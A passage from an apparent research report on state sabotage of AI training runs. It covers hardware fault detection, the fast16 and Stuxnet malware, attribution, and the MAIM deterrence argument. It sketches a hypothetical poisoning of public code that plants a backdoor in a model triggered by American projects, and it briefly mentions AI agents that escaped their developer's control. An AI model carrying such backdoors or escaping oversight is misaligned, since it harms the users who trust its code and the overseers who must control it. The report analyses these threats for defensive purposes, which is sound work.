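Google has automated this first stage. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that the software immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 repeats and 15 cases of corruption. Google can now find a faulty chip within minutes instead of many hours. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd,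 Wiesner and Kao introduced errors into models with up to 1.3 billion weights and found that repeating the latest step could undo most of the harm.

If the fault persists, engineers move the job to other hardware. Testing the original machines one by one is slow, and standard tools miss many defects. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic program finds only 70% of silent corruption cases in ByteDance's clusters. One such fault took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate.

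ByteDance therefore has a way to find one bad machine with two rounds of replays. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, engineers divide them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and run a reduced version of the job on each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, they group the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups, so it must be the faulty one.

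This method assumes that a single machine is at fault, which ByteDance says is typical of silent corruption. Malicious firmware on every machine would make that assumption false. All the groups might then fail, or all might produce the same wrong answer.

Comparing copies of the model takes less compute than repeating the work. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly comparing hashes of the weights held by different replicas, which should be identical. The developers added this check to find defective GPUs, but it also exposed software bugs that would otherwise have caused the model to drift slowly.

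When the hardware seems healthy, engineers look for a harmful change in the code, settings or data. They can do this by bisection, which means undoing half of the recent changes, testing again, and repeating with whichever half contains the fault. Nine tests are enough to search 512 changes. If the fault causes an immediate crash, this may take an afternoon. If it appears only after 5,000 steps, nine tests require 45,000 steps, a tenth of the K2 flagship's pretraining. Bisection can fail when two changes are harmful only in combination, or when normal variation between runs is as large as the fault's effect.

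Checking a run by replaying all of it costs about as much as the original run. Replaying the 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 GPUs would take 21 million GPU-hours, or roughly $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour. It would also occupy the cluster for another 54 days.

A developer could replay only a sample of the run. With 90 saved checkpoints, it might repeat 20 randomly chosen intervals between them, using 22% of the original compute. If someone had tampered with nine intervals, the sample would include at least one of them about 91% of the time. With only one such interval, the chance would be 22%.

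Even an exact match shows only that the hardware followed its instructions and that nobody changed the weights in between. If an intruder had put a harmful learning rate in the official settings, the replay would use the same rate and produce the same weak model.

### Are twenty extra faults suspicious?

Failure records can reveal an attack only if its effects stand out from chance variation. Suppose, for illustration, that a run like Llama 3 normally has 419 unexpected stops and an attacker causes 20 more. If stops happen independently, the total typically varies by about the square root of the average, and √419 is about 20. Chance alone would therefore produce 439 or more stops in roughly one run out of six.

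The 20 extra stops would stand out if they all fell into one rare category. Silent data corruption caused six of Llama 3's stops, so the typical variation is about √6, or 2.4. A rise from 6 to 26 is more than eight times that. If the stops were independent, the chance of a rise that large would be less than one in 500 million.

The stops are not independent, however. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 stops from numerical errors to seven servers, about five stops for each. At that rate, six stops would come from about one bad server and 26 from about five. If one bad server is normal, the odds of finding five or more by chance are about 1 in 270. That is still unusual enough to justify examining the servers, but it is not evidence of an attack. Checking all 18 categories in Meta's table also raises the chance of finding something odd in at least one.

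A whole category of faults can become more common without sabotage. PCIe faults were negligible in an earlier version of Meta's job but later caused 122 stops. Meta also saw more storage drives fail, largely because of a bug in the drives' firmware. A saboteur who attacked firmware might leave very similar records.

### How far a weak run should raise suspicion

A similar calculation shows how much a disappointing model says about sabotage. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an attacker sabotages 1% of runs. A sabotaged run produces a weak model 90% of the time, and an ordinary run does so 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, ten are sabotaged and nine of those turn out weak. Of the 990 ordinary runs, 198 also turn out weak. The probability that a given weak run was sabotaged is

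9 / (9 + 198) ≈ 4%

Now suppose investigators find a trace that is 50 times more likely after sabotage than without it, such as a checkpoint that changed when no authorised program was running. The nine sabotaged runs then count 50 times as much:

(9 × 50) / (9 × 50 + 198) ≈ 69%

The answer depends heavily on how common sabotage was assumed to be at the start.

| Share of runs sabotaged | Probability after a weak result | Probability after the trace as well |
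|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 33% | 96% |

Nobody knows what share of failed or weak runs are caused by attacks, and the share might be much higher than usual during a crisis between two rival states. Two investigators who assume different shares could therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether an attack took place. The strength of the evidence is also uncertain. An unfamiliar login would be weak evidence in a laboratory where staff often share accounts, and an intruder may have deleted better evidence.

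If the assumed chance that any given run was sabotaged is 1%, about 96% of weak runs have some other cause. A developer that searched for a saboteur after every weak run would waste a lot of time. It would do better to collect signed logs and file hashes during every run, so that it has useful evidence if it ever needs to investigate.

### Is sabotage easy to detect?

Banerjee and Aarne expect routine tests to expose lost capability, and logged training losses to expose crude changes to the weights. Weights that someone has set to zero are also easy to see in the weights file.

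An accident at Meta supports them. Salpekar and colleagues report that 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers traced those weights to a server and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. A saboteur who made a change that large would probably be caught before long.

Engineers can find a defect without knowing its cause. Meta's investigations of numerical errors took from several hours to several days, even though the fault lay in one of a few servers and nobody was trying to hide it. ByteDance dismissed its intern one to three months after the first alleged tampering.

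Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with during training. Saving everything at each step would solve this, but they expect it to need too much storage. At 12 bytes per weight for the model and its optimiser, 450,000 copies of the K2 flagship would fill about 2 million terabytes.

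Undetectable damage may not matter, because sabotage has failed if the model performs as well as its developer expected. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the drifting weights went unnoticed because the models still worked.

This reply is convincing for changes too small to affect performance, but less so for a moderate weakness present from the start of a run, because the developer then has no record of healthy training to compare with and can easily blame its own design. The disagreement also depends on who needs to know the cause. A government deciding whether to buy a model can test it and reject it if it is weak without learning why, but the developer has to know why before it can train a better one.

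## Past covert sabotage by states and the problem of naming the attacker

The closest known parallel to corrupting a training run is fast16, malware from about 2005 that made engineering software calculate wrong answers. A state almost certainly built it. It stayed out of public view until April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne described it in *fast16* (2026). Stuxnet, better-known malware from the same period, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. In both cases outside analysts worked out what the malware did, but they needed leaks to make much more progress in identifying who had made it.

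### How fast16 corrupted a calculation

The malware's two main parts were a carrier program, which copied itself from one Windows computer to another, and a driver, which ran deep inside the operating system and did the sabotage. The driver altered other programs' instructions as the computer read them from disk into memory, but left the copy on the disk unchanged. Reinstalling those programs would therefore not have helped, and comparing the stored file with a clean copy would probably have shown no difference.

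The driver chose its targets by looking for programs that carried a marker from Intel's compiler, then searching their instructions for matches to 101 rules. SentinelOne ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The best matches were three engineering packages, including LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) then confirmed that LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, were targets. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN.

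Most of the rules redirect the program or record where it keeps its data. One inserts a block of floating-point arithmetic, the kind computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) worked out within days how this block changes values: small ones pass through unchanged, larger ones shrink along a straight line, and the largest become a fixed number. Reversemode could not tell what the values measured. The malware's settings included the numbers 19, 48 and 60, with no units.

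In May, Symantec identified the quantity the malware checked as density, in grams per cubic centimetre. The malware acted only when a simulation used certain models of high explosives. In its main forms, it also acted only after the material's density passed 30. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only when explosives compress it as they do in a nuclear bomb. A car crash simulation on an infected computer would have given correct results.

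Above that density, the malware reduced the calculated pressure. If the reduction follows a straight line, as Symantec describes, then

reported value = true value × [1 − (1 − *f*) × (ρ − 30) / (ρₑ − 30)]

where ρ is the density, ρₑ the density at which the line ends and *f* the fraction of the true value left at that point. Symantec found five combinations of *f* and ρₑ, which give the following results.

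| Program | Line ends at | Share of true value reported at density 31 | At density 33 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LS-DYNA | 1% at density 60 | 97% | 90% |
| AUTODYN | 42% at density 60 | 98% | 94% |
| AUTODYN | 10% at density 47 | 95% | 84% |
| AUTODYN | 8% at density 48 | 95% | 85% |
| AUTODYN | 10% at density 40 | 91% | 73% |

In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Zetter reports David Albright's estimate that engineers would probably have accepted values 1–5% too low. Albright is a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes. By his standard, most versions were hard to notice just above the threshold and much easier at higher densities. Another of the malware's methods cut some values straight to 10%, which an expert might well have spotted.

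Analysts disagree about what the engineers would have concluded. In Zetter's account, the false pressures made it seem that the uranium had not been squeezed hard enough, so a sound design looked like a failure. But when Symantec tested the LS-DYNA version, the simulated material compressed more than it should have, which might have made a poor design look good. This is probably because the program calculates the material's resistance from the pressure, so a lower pressure lets it shrink further. Symantec leaves both possibilities open, and also the possibility that the results made no sense.

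The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. The rule groups suggest that the attackers added support for an older build after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the older software in the hope of better results. If so, the attackers knew about the switch and adapted to it.

Running the calculation on a clean computer would have exposed the error, but the carrier made clean computers harder to find. It spread across the local network through shared folders, often relying on weak administrator passwords. An engineer who tried a colleague's machine could get the same wrong answer and reasonably blame the design. The malware did not install itself on computers where it detected any of 18 security products, so a protected computer might have given the right answer. Replaying part of a training run on a second cluster can miss sabotage in the same way if both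 clusters use the same malicious library or firmware.

### How firm is the link to the United States?

The strongest clue to who made fast16 came from hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. One tool helped the agency's operators recognise other countries' malware on a computer they had broken into. Its guidance was usually to be cautious or withdraw, but for fast16 it was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about the malware and did not regard it as a threat, which is consistent with either an American operation or an ally's.

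The code itself gives less evidence of who the attacker was. It contains version labels in a style that Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s. SentinelOne takes these as a sign of experienced engineers from a government or military background, but many countries employed such people. The knowledge of nuclear weapon design rules out more countries, but still leaves more than one.

SentinelOne does not attribute the Fast16 malware to any government. Zetter suggests that the United States, Israel or another ally was behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Fast16 Malware* (2026), calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. When reporters for NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* asked about it, the NSA and CIA provided no information and the Israeli military did not reply.

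The victim's identity is also inferred. Iranian researchers used both programs, and Albright considers Iran the likely target, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, the Institute's analysis in Homeland Security News Wire, calls Iran a credible target. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who found the sample for SentinelOne, told NPR that nobody had heard of such sabotage in that period against anything except Iran's nuclear programme. The lack of other known cases is weak evidence, because fast16 itself was unknown outside a few agencies.

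Someone uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, in October 2017. Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019 but could not decipher it. His colleague Vitaly Kamluk deciphered it in about two weeks in 2026, while preparing a test of whether AI models could do so. He had several models check his work. Better tools could shorten the next such investigation considerably if someone has kept a copy of the malware.

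### Where the parallel with training fails

A bomb designer who cannot carry out a test explosion has to rely mostly on simulations. Albright believes Iran's reduced weapons work after 2003 depended on simulations for this reason. An AI developer, however, can test the finished model directly, and a false number in the training software cannot hide the model's poor answers from someone who examines them on a clean machine.

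Training also tolerates errors that a physics simulation would not. The makers of fast16 knew which value to change in a simulation of compressed uranium, and at what density. A training run has no single correct set of weights, unlike a simulation with a correct answer, and later steps can compensate for a small error, as they did in most of Ma and colleagues' tests. An attacker would have to find an error that training does not correct, probably without being able to test it on the victim's model first.

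Training software also changes faster than the programs fast16 targeted. The makers of fast16 had to keep up with about ten builds of commercial programs over several years, while a frontier developer may change its own training code many times in one run. Any of those changes could disable malware that searches for an exact sequence of instructions. The libraries and firmware beneath the training code change less often, so they would be more stable targets.

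The parallel is much closer for the small experiments that guide the design of a large run. Malware could lead a developer to abandon a promising method, without damaging any model, by lowering the method's scores by 2% on every machine in the cluster.

### Stuxnet and the dispute over delay

Stuxnet's effects are easier to count because it attacked machinery. It targeted the system that controlled Natanz's centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. That system was not connected to the internet. According to Zetter, the attackers registered the malware's command servers in November 2005, tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006 and got the malware into Natanz in the autumn of 2007 through a mole working for the Dutch. This timeline undercuts SentinelOne's description of fast16 as five years older than Stuxnet, since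 both were in development in 2005.

Stuxnet recorded normal readings at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and showed them to operators while it drove the centrifuges outside their limits. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes two versions of the attack. The earlier, more complex one raised the pressure inside the centrifuges, while the later, less carefully hidden one changed their speed. The operation stayed hidden for about three years, until copies of the malware spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash. Until then, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Iranian scientists blamed faulty equipment, poor quality control or design flaws.

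Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges from its Natanz enrichment plant, roughly a fifth of those then running. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, says Stuxnet may have met a limited goal of breaking some machines while remaining hard to detect. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

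American officials estimated that Stuxnet set Iran back by a year and a half to two years. But the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, cites international inspectors' figures showing that Iran ran more centrifuges during the attack and raised its output of low-enriched uranium from 80 to 120 kilograms a month. In a later report quoted by the Iran Times, Albright's institute said that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

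Output might have risen faster without the attack, so its rise does not prove that the attack failed. But the direct loss looks small. If a fifth of the centrifuges had stood idle for six months, the plant would have lost about five weeks of production. An estimate of a two-year delay must therefore rest mostly on other effects, such as cancelled expansion, time spent on investigations and a shortage of parts.

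The shortage may have been real. The same report estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, had installed 9,000 and had broken another 1,000 in routine use. That would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more, and Stuxnet used up about 1,000 of those. Routine use broke about as many centrifuges as the attack did, which helps explain why engineers did not suspect sabotage sooner.

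Stuxnet continued to cause some harm after it was discovered. Zetter argues that Iranian engineers then had to consider sabotage whenever something went wrong. An AI developer that found one attack might likewise spend weeks checking runs that nobody had tampered with.

### Farewell and Merlin

States have also sabotaged rivals by letting them obtain faulty goods. In the early 1980s, a KGB officer with the French code name Farewell revealed which Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to steal. Gus Weiss, an American official involved in the response, later wrote that the CIA and its partners secretly supplied the Soviets with defective chips, turbines and plans. Thomas Reed, another former official, wrote in his 2004 memoir that doctored control software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Reed's claim is doubtful, because no public document confirms it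 and a former KGB officer from the region denied it, attributing a smaller explosion that year to poor construction.

In Operation Merlin, the CIA used a Russian engineer to pass flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iranian officials in Vienna in 2000. The journalist James Risen wrote in *State of War* (2006) that the engineer noticed a flaw and hinted at it to the Iranians, so the plans may have helped them. CIA witnesses defended the operation at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former officer convicted of leaking it. There is no public proof that the plans delayed or helped Iran. The operation relied on the victim being unable to check what it had received, and a developer that trains on another company's synthetic data faces the same danger.

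### From diagnosis to a name

After engineers establish that an unauthorised program changed the weights in a checkpoint, investigators still have to attribute the attack. They have to find out which account ran the program, who controlled the account, whom that person worked for and whether a government gave the order. The strength of the evidence can vary from one step to the next.

Investigators usually start with the malware. Its coding style, creation dates and shared code may resemble those of a known group, but an attacker can fake all of these. The fast16 carrier, for example, copied its file dates from a genuine part of Windows. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces that pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence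 officers.

Copying a known attacker's style has become easier. Amir (2026) reports in *How the mighty have fallen* that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, apparently made with the help of AI, appeared on GitHub in September. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that a particular state carried out an attack, and then find code that resembles its earlier malware. If the resemblance is 20 times likelier when that state is responsible, the probability rises to 90%. If anyone can copy the code, and the resemblance is therefore only twice as likely when that state is responsible, the probability rises to 46%.

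The attackers' infrastructure is a second source of evidence. Attackers rent servers and register internet addresses, and sometimes reuse them. The dates on the Stuxnet servers helped researchers reconstruct the malware's history. But a careful group can hide its location by working through machines it has hacked in other countries. Sabotage inside an offline training cluster may need no outside server, in which case investigators have only the cluster's own logs.

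Intelligence agencies can also draw on intercepted messages, informants or access to the attacker's own computers. This evidence is often decisive, but it is the hardest to publish. The public case against the United States and Israel over Stuxnet relies heavily on what unnamed officials told journalists, and the case over fast16 relies on stolen NSA files. Neither leak was part of a normal investigation, and a developer can't count on a similar leak.

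American agencies attach a level of confidence (high, moderate or low) to their judgements, based on the quality of the evidence. The level is separate from how likely they think the conclusion is. An agency might judge that a state was probably responsible but have only low confidence because all its evidence comes from one informant. Outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to check either the likelihood or the confidence level.

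Investigators of a sabotaged training run may have many suspects. An employee may act out of a private grievance, as ByteDance alleges its former intern did, or for a state, as the mole at Natanz did, and the logs could look identical. Criminals may damage a run while looking for something to sell or while demanding a ransom, and some work for governments as well as for themselves. A rival company has an obvious motive, and if its government also wants it to win, investigators may be unable to tell whether the company or the government ordered the attack. Since July 2026, they have also had to consider AI models, because traces like those of OpenAI's escaped agents could easily look like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

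### The choice to accuse

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that the quality of attribution depends partly on how much is politically at stake, because governments put more effort into the cases that matter to them. A government that identifies the attacker may still keep quiet, because naming it can reveal how the government found out and lead the public to expect retaliation. But silence also makes a second attack less risky for the attacker. A state that wants its sabotage to deter a rival has less need for secrecy and could let the rival know who did it.

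An accusation also has to convince people who distrust the accuser. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, praises the technical work on fast16 and treats the malware as American. But it also describes the publication of that work as part of an American campaign of intimidation in the Middle East. NPR reports that Guerrero-Saade contacted American and Israeli intelligence before he published and met no objection. Such contact may be ordinary courtesy, but it does not reassure suspicious Chinese readers. If China and the United States each had a failed training run, each side's experts would probably discount the other's evidence of sabotage in the same way.

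Companies can delay attribution by hiding their failures. A developer that is raising money or trying to keep customers has reason to call a lost month of training a technical problem, and it may believe that it was one. Meanwhile it deletes old logs and reuses suspect machines. Secrecy also prevents investigators from comparing cases. A strange fault at one company means little by itself, but the same fault at three competitors would suggest a common attacker or supplier.

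### Preparation and secrecy

Stuxnet and fast16 show that states will spend years on covert technical sabotage, that it takes a lot of knowledge, and that it can stay hidden for a long time. Stuxnet's makers took about two years to go from registering its servers to getting it into Natanz, and the plant used the same basic centrifuge design throughout. A frontier developer may start and finish several models in that time. An attacker would therefore do better to prepare to attack infrastructure that the company keeps from one run to the next, rather than a single run, and decide later which run to sabotage.

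Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) disputes the idea that cyberweapons mainly help weak states against strong ones. It argues that Stuxnet's complexity favoured rich and experienced attackers, and that its results were modest. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains modest results more generally, arguing that an attacker who wants more speed, stronger effects or tighter control usually has to give up some of the other two. The later version of Stuxnet fits this well, since it spread more aggressively and then escaped. A state trying to delay a rival's model by a fixed date would be under pressure to hurry, which should make its attack weaker or easier to discover.

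AI may loosen these limits by shortening preparation, even if it can't supply a mole or reveal a company's plans. The historical record is also a biased sample, because the public learns only about operations that leaked, spread too far or left a copy in an archive. Those still hidden may include some that worked better than Stuxnet and some that failed so completely that the victim never noticed.

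## The case that states would attack training before deployment

The best-known argument that states will sabotage AI development is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that built and controlled superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, could dominate its rivals, and that if the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

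Training is prominent in their list of targets, but they write about AI projects as a whole. The narrower claim that a state would attack training before it attacked models already in use needs additional arguments, some of which are weak.

### The escalation ladder

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes measures that escalate from mild to severe. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building, then turns to covert sabotage. Insiders, possibly under blackmail, tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, while hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Nobody can predict exactly how good a new model will be, so a poor result does not look like an attack.

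If this fails, the state can launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It can then escalate to a physical strike on the data centre, which the authors think will probably be unnecessary. Beyond that, it can escalate to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

To keep any such conflict limited, the authors urge states to tell dangerous projects apart from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers, and to build data centres away from cities. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks said a state could simply disable the power plant that supplies a data centre. That would stop a training run, but it would also stop everything else at the site.

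Delaney is one of a few other writers who expect attacks on training. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, he considers what China might do if it feared American artificial superintelligence (ASI). He ranks cyberattacks on training runs and data centres as the mildest and most likely measure. More severe and less likely measures include hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating researchers, firing missiles and using nuclear weapons. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, and about a 60% chance that it would then attack hard enough to delay American development by at least six months. Multiplying these personal estimates gives a 42% chance of both. The estimates don't indicate whether China would prefer to attack training runs or data centres, because Delaney groups the two together.

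*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a policy brief for the America First Policy Institute, warns that China could delete checkpoints, add subtle bugs to training code or take data centres offline. It presents these as attacks China might eventually try, and gives no example of any having happened.

### The argument in four steps

The conclusion that a state would attack training first depends on four claims, only some of which come from Hendrycks and his co-authors.

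1. The attacker wants to stop a capability before it exists. This is the core of *Superintelligence Strategy*.
2. An attack on a finished model only interrupts service, because the owner can copy the weights. This is an added step, which the argument needs in order to single out training.
3. A training run is concentrated in one place and lasts for months. Hendrycks and his colleagues make this point about AI development in general, and applying it to a single run is a further step.
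4. Covert damage is less likely than an open attack to provoke retaliation. The order of the ladder implies this.

### Knowing which run to stop

To stop a capability in advance, a state has to know that it is coming. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks accepted that some dangerous capabilities would not lead one superpower to sabotage another. Expert skill in virology, for instance, would worry superpowers mainly because terrorists could use it, so they would have reason to cooperate. He thought sabotage was more likely over capabilities that upset the nuclear balance, such as finding submarines or designing much better missile defences.

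Developers don't train separate models for purposes such as AI research or finding security flaws. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model trained to write software will probably also get better at AI research. Developers cannot forecast how good their next model will be at finding security flaws, and a foreign government would have to make the same forecast from outside the company. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable through post-training and better tools.

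A state could easily misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials watch China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. A state could also miss real progress, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

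Even if a state sabotages the right training run, its rival still has the previous model. If that model is already dangerous, the attack comes too late. The case for attacking during training is strongest when one run is likely to produce a large, sudden gain and the attacker knows this while the run is still going.

### What an attack on each target would destroy

A finished model is a file. At two bytes per weight, the 375 billion weights of the K2 flagship take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. If someone destroys the data centre that serves such a model, its owner can load a copy elsewhere, provided it has enough chips.

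But developers can copy checkpoints too, so a developer that kept recent copies at another site could lose its whole cluster and still keep nearly all its progress. It would mainly lose chips and time, whether the attacker struck training or deployment.

A training run is harder to move than a public service because it needs a huge number of closely connected chips, while a service can spread over many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that protecting these projects against state sabotage would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer less competitive.

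*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the essay by Wildeford and Delaney that Hendrycks and Khoja were answering, argued that a developer could move a damaged run to another site, spread it over several sites or build in secret. All three would be slow or expensive today, so a training run is probably still a more concentrated target than a deployed model for now.

Even when computing is concentrated at one site, it is hard to disrupt only the training run. According to Help Net Security, Project Rainier in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. A run on 100,000 similar processors, about the scale of GPT-6 Astra's, would occupy roughly a fifth of the site. Cutting the power would also stop whatever ran on the other four-fifths, which might include services for hospitals or banks. To spare those users, the attacker would need access to the training job itself.

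An attacker may also want to cause an interruption. In wartime, an army that plans its supplies with AI could suffer badly if it lost the AI for a week. In *Red Kraken*, a wargame by the American think tank CSIS, an AI agent playing China attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the American side had left undefended, targeting the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. The agent was trying to disrupt military supplies, and for that goal a system already in use was clearly the better target. Its choice is only weak evidence of how China would treat an AI company.

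### Retaliation and the law

Covert sabotage is hard to diagnose and attribute, which lowers the risk of retaliation without removing it. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mahmood calls direct sabotage of American training a substantial escalation. If Washington took that view, it might consider an attack serious even if the attacker thought it was mild.

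Banerjee and Aarne also mention that a state might hold back because it has only a limited supply of secret software flaws to exploit, and using one may reveal it. The state might prefer to save its best flaws for a military target.

International law may restrict data sabotage less than one might expect. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, summarise a 2024 book chapter on the subject in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence, with the target's consent or with the Security Council's authorisation. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force.

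International law also forbids intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide. Whether an operation breaks this rule depends mostly on its purpose. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices might be unlawful coercion, but a carefully designed operation might avoid the prohibition. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, though they do not advocate such sabotage and say each case would need its own analysis.

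On this reasoning, quietly slowing a rival is legally safer than MAIM, because a deterrent threat is meant to make the rival change its plans. The analysis covers only attacks on data. Many people regard Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, as a use of force, although no state has officially said so. Malware that ruined GPUs by overheating them would be closer to Stuxnet than to poisoning training data.

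Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack or an imminent one, so the United States could not justify forcible sabotage as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to shift as governments understand the stakes. That may happen, but this is a political forecast, and it has little support in current law as Corn and Jensen read it.

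An attacker that stayed below the threshold of force could still face a response in kind. For example, a victim that found malware in its training cluster could plant malware in the attacker's cluster.

### Why a spy might prefer to steal

A spy who sabotages a training run risks losing the access needed to steal later models. Suppose a spy copies each new model and has a 20% chance of being discovered each time. The spy will copy five models on average before losing access. If sabotaging each run raises the chance of discovery to 50%, the average falls to two. The state would then spoil two models but steal three fewer, and the two it did steal would be worse because of the sabotage.

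A state just behind the leader is usually better off using its access to steal from the leader than losing that access by sabotaging a training run. Wildeford and Delaney argue that theft could let China stay competitive even if its own industry could not keep up, in which case it would have less reason to fear American dominance. Sabotage makes more sense if the leader is about to pull far ahead, because later thefts might come too late, or if the spy expects to lose access soon anyway.

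Chinese companies can learn from American models without breaking in, by training their own models on the American models' answers, a method called distillation. Mahmood cites Anthropic's report that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, with the Chinese developer MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. A company that catches up this way benefits when the leader's next training run succeeds.

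The best reply is that stolen weights are of limited use without chips. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. In his interview, Hendrycks imagined a company running 100,000 copies of an AI researcher. A thief with the same model and a fifth of the chips could run only 20,000. Delaney also doubts that theft alone would keep China competitive, and suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage training because Russia cannot compete in AI. The chance to steal a model is therefore a strong reason for a close follower not to sabotage training, but a weaker one for a state that has fallen far behind.

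A comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing weights is arguably a form of MAIM, since it narrows the gap between rivals. This supports the general idea that states will interfere with each other's projects, but not the claim that they would attack training, because the victim's run would finish unharmed.

### A subverted model or a weak one

An attacker with access to training could also subvert the model instead of weakening it. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional scenario set in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese operatives steal the login details of several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters and then fill public code repositories with text that will pass them. The resulting model writes normal code for most people but adds subtle security flaws when it recognises an American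 project. The company discovers this nine months after release, when nobody can tell which software is safe.

If the operatives had merely made the model weaker, customers could have switched to a competitor. Subversion gives the operatives access to banks, defence contractors and government agencies, and it keeps working for as long as people trust the model.

This scenario is hypothetical, and the plan would work only if the poison survived filtering and post-training, triggered only in the right places and escaped notice in millions of pieces of code. A state that wanted to be sure of causing a delay by a particular date would probably choose something simpler. But the example shows that a state could attack training without trying to stop it, because here the attacker benefits only once the model is deployed.

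Subversion could also slow a rival. Delaney suggests that China could make the United States reluctant to use American models for military purposes by planting backdoors in them, or just by claiming to have done so. A false claim would take almost no effort, and it would be more believable from a state that had already shown it could get into the developer's systems.

### When using a model helps to build the next one

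The distinction between training and deployment becomes less useful once models do much of a developer's research. Besides serving the public, the developer is then running thousands of copies internally to write the code, design the experiments and supervise the runs that produce the next model.

Suppose that AI makes a company's research *s* times as fast as it would be without AI. If an attacker cuts off the company's internal use of its models, research continues at the old speed, and the delay is

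delay = length of outage × (1 − 1/*s*)

If AI doubles the speed of research, a four-week AI outage delays progress by two weeks. If AI makes research ten times faster, the delay is 3.6 weeks, nearly as long as if the whole programme had stopped for those four weeks. These figures assume that the researchers still remember how to work without AI and that nothing else breaks, so the real delay could be longer.

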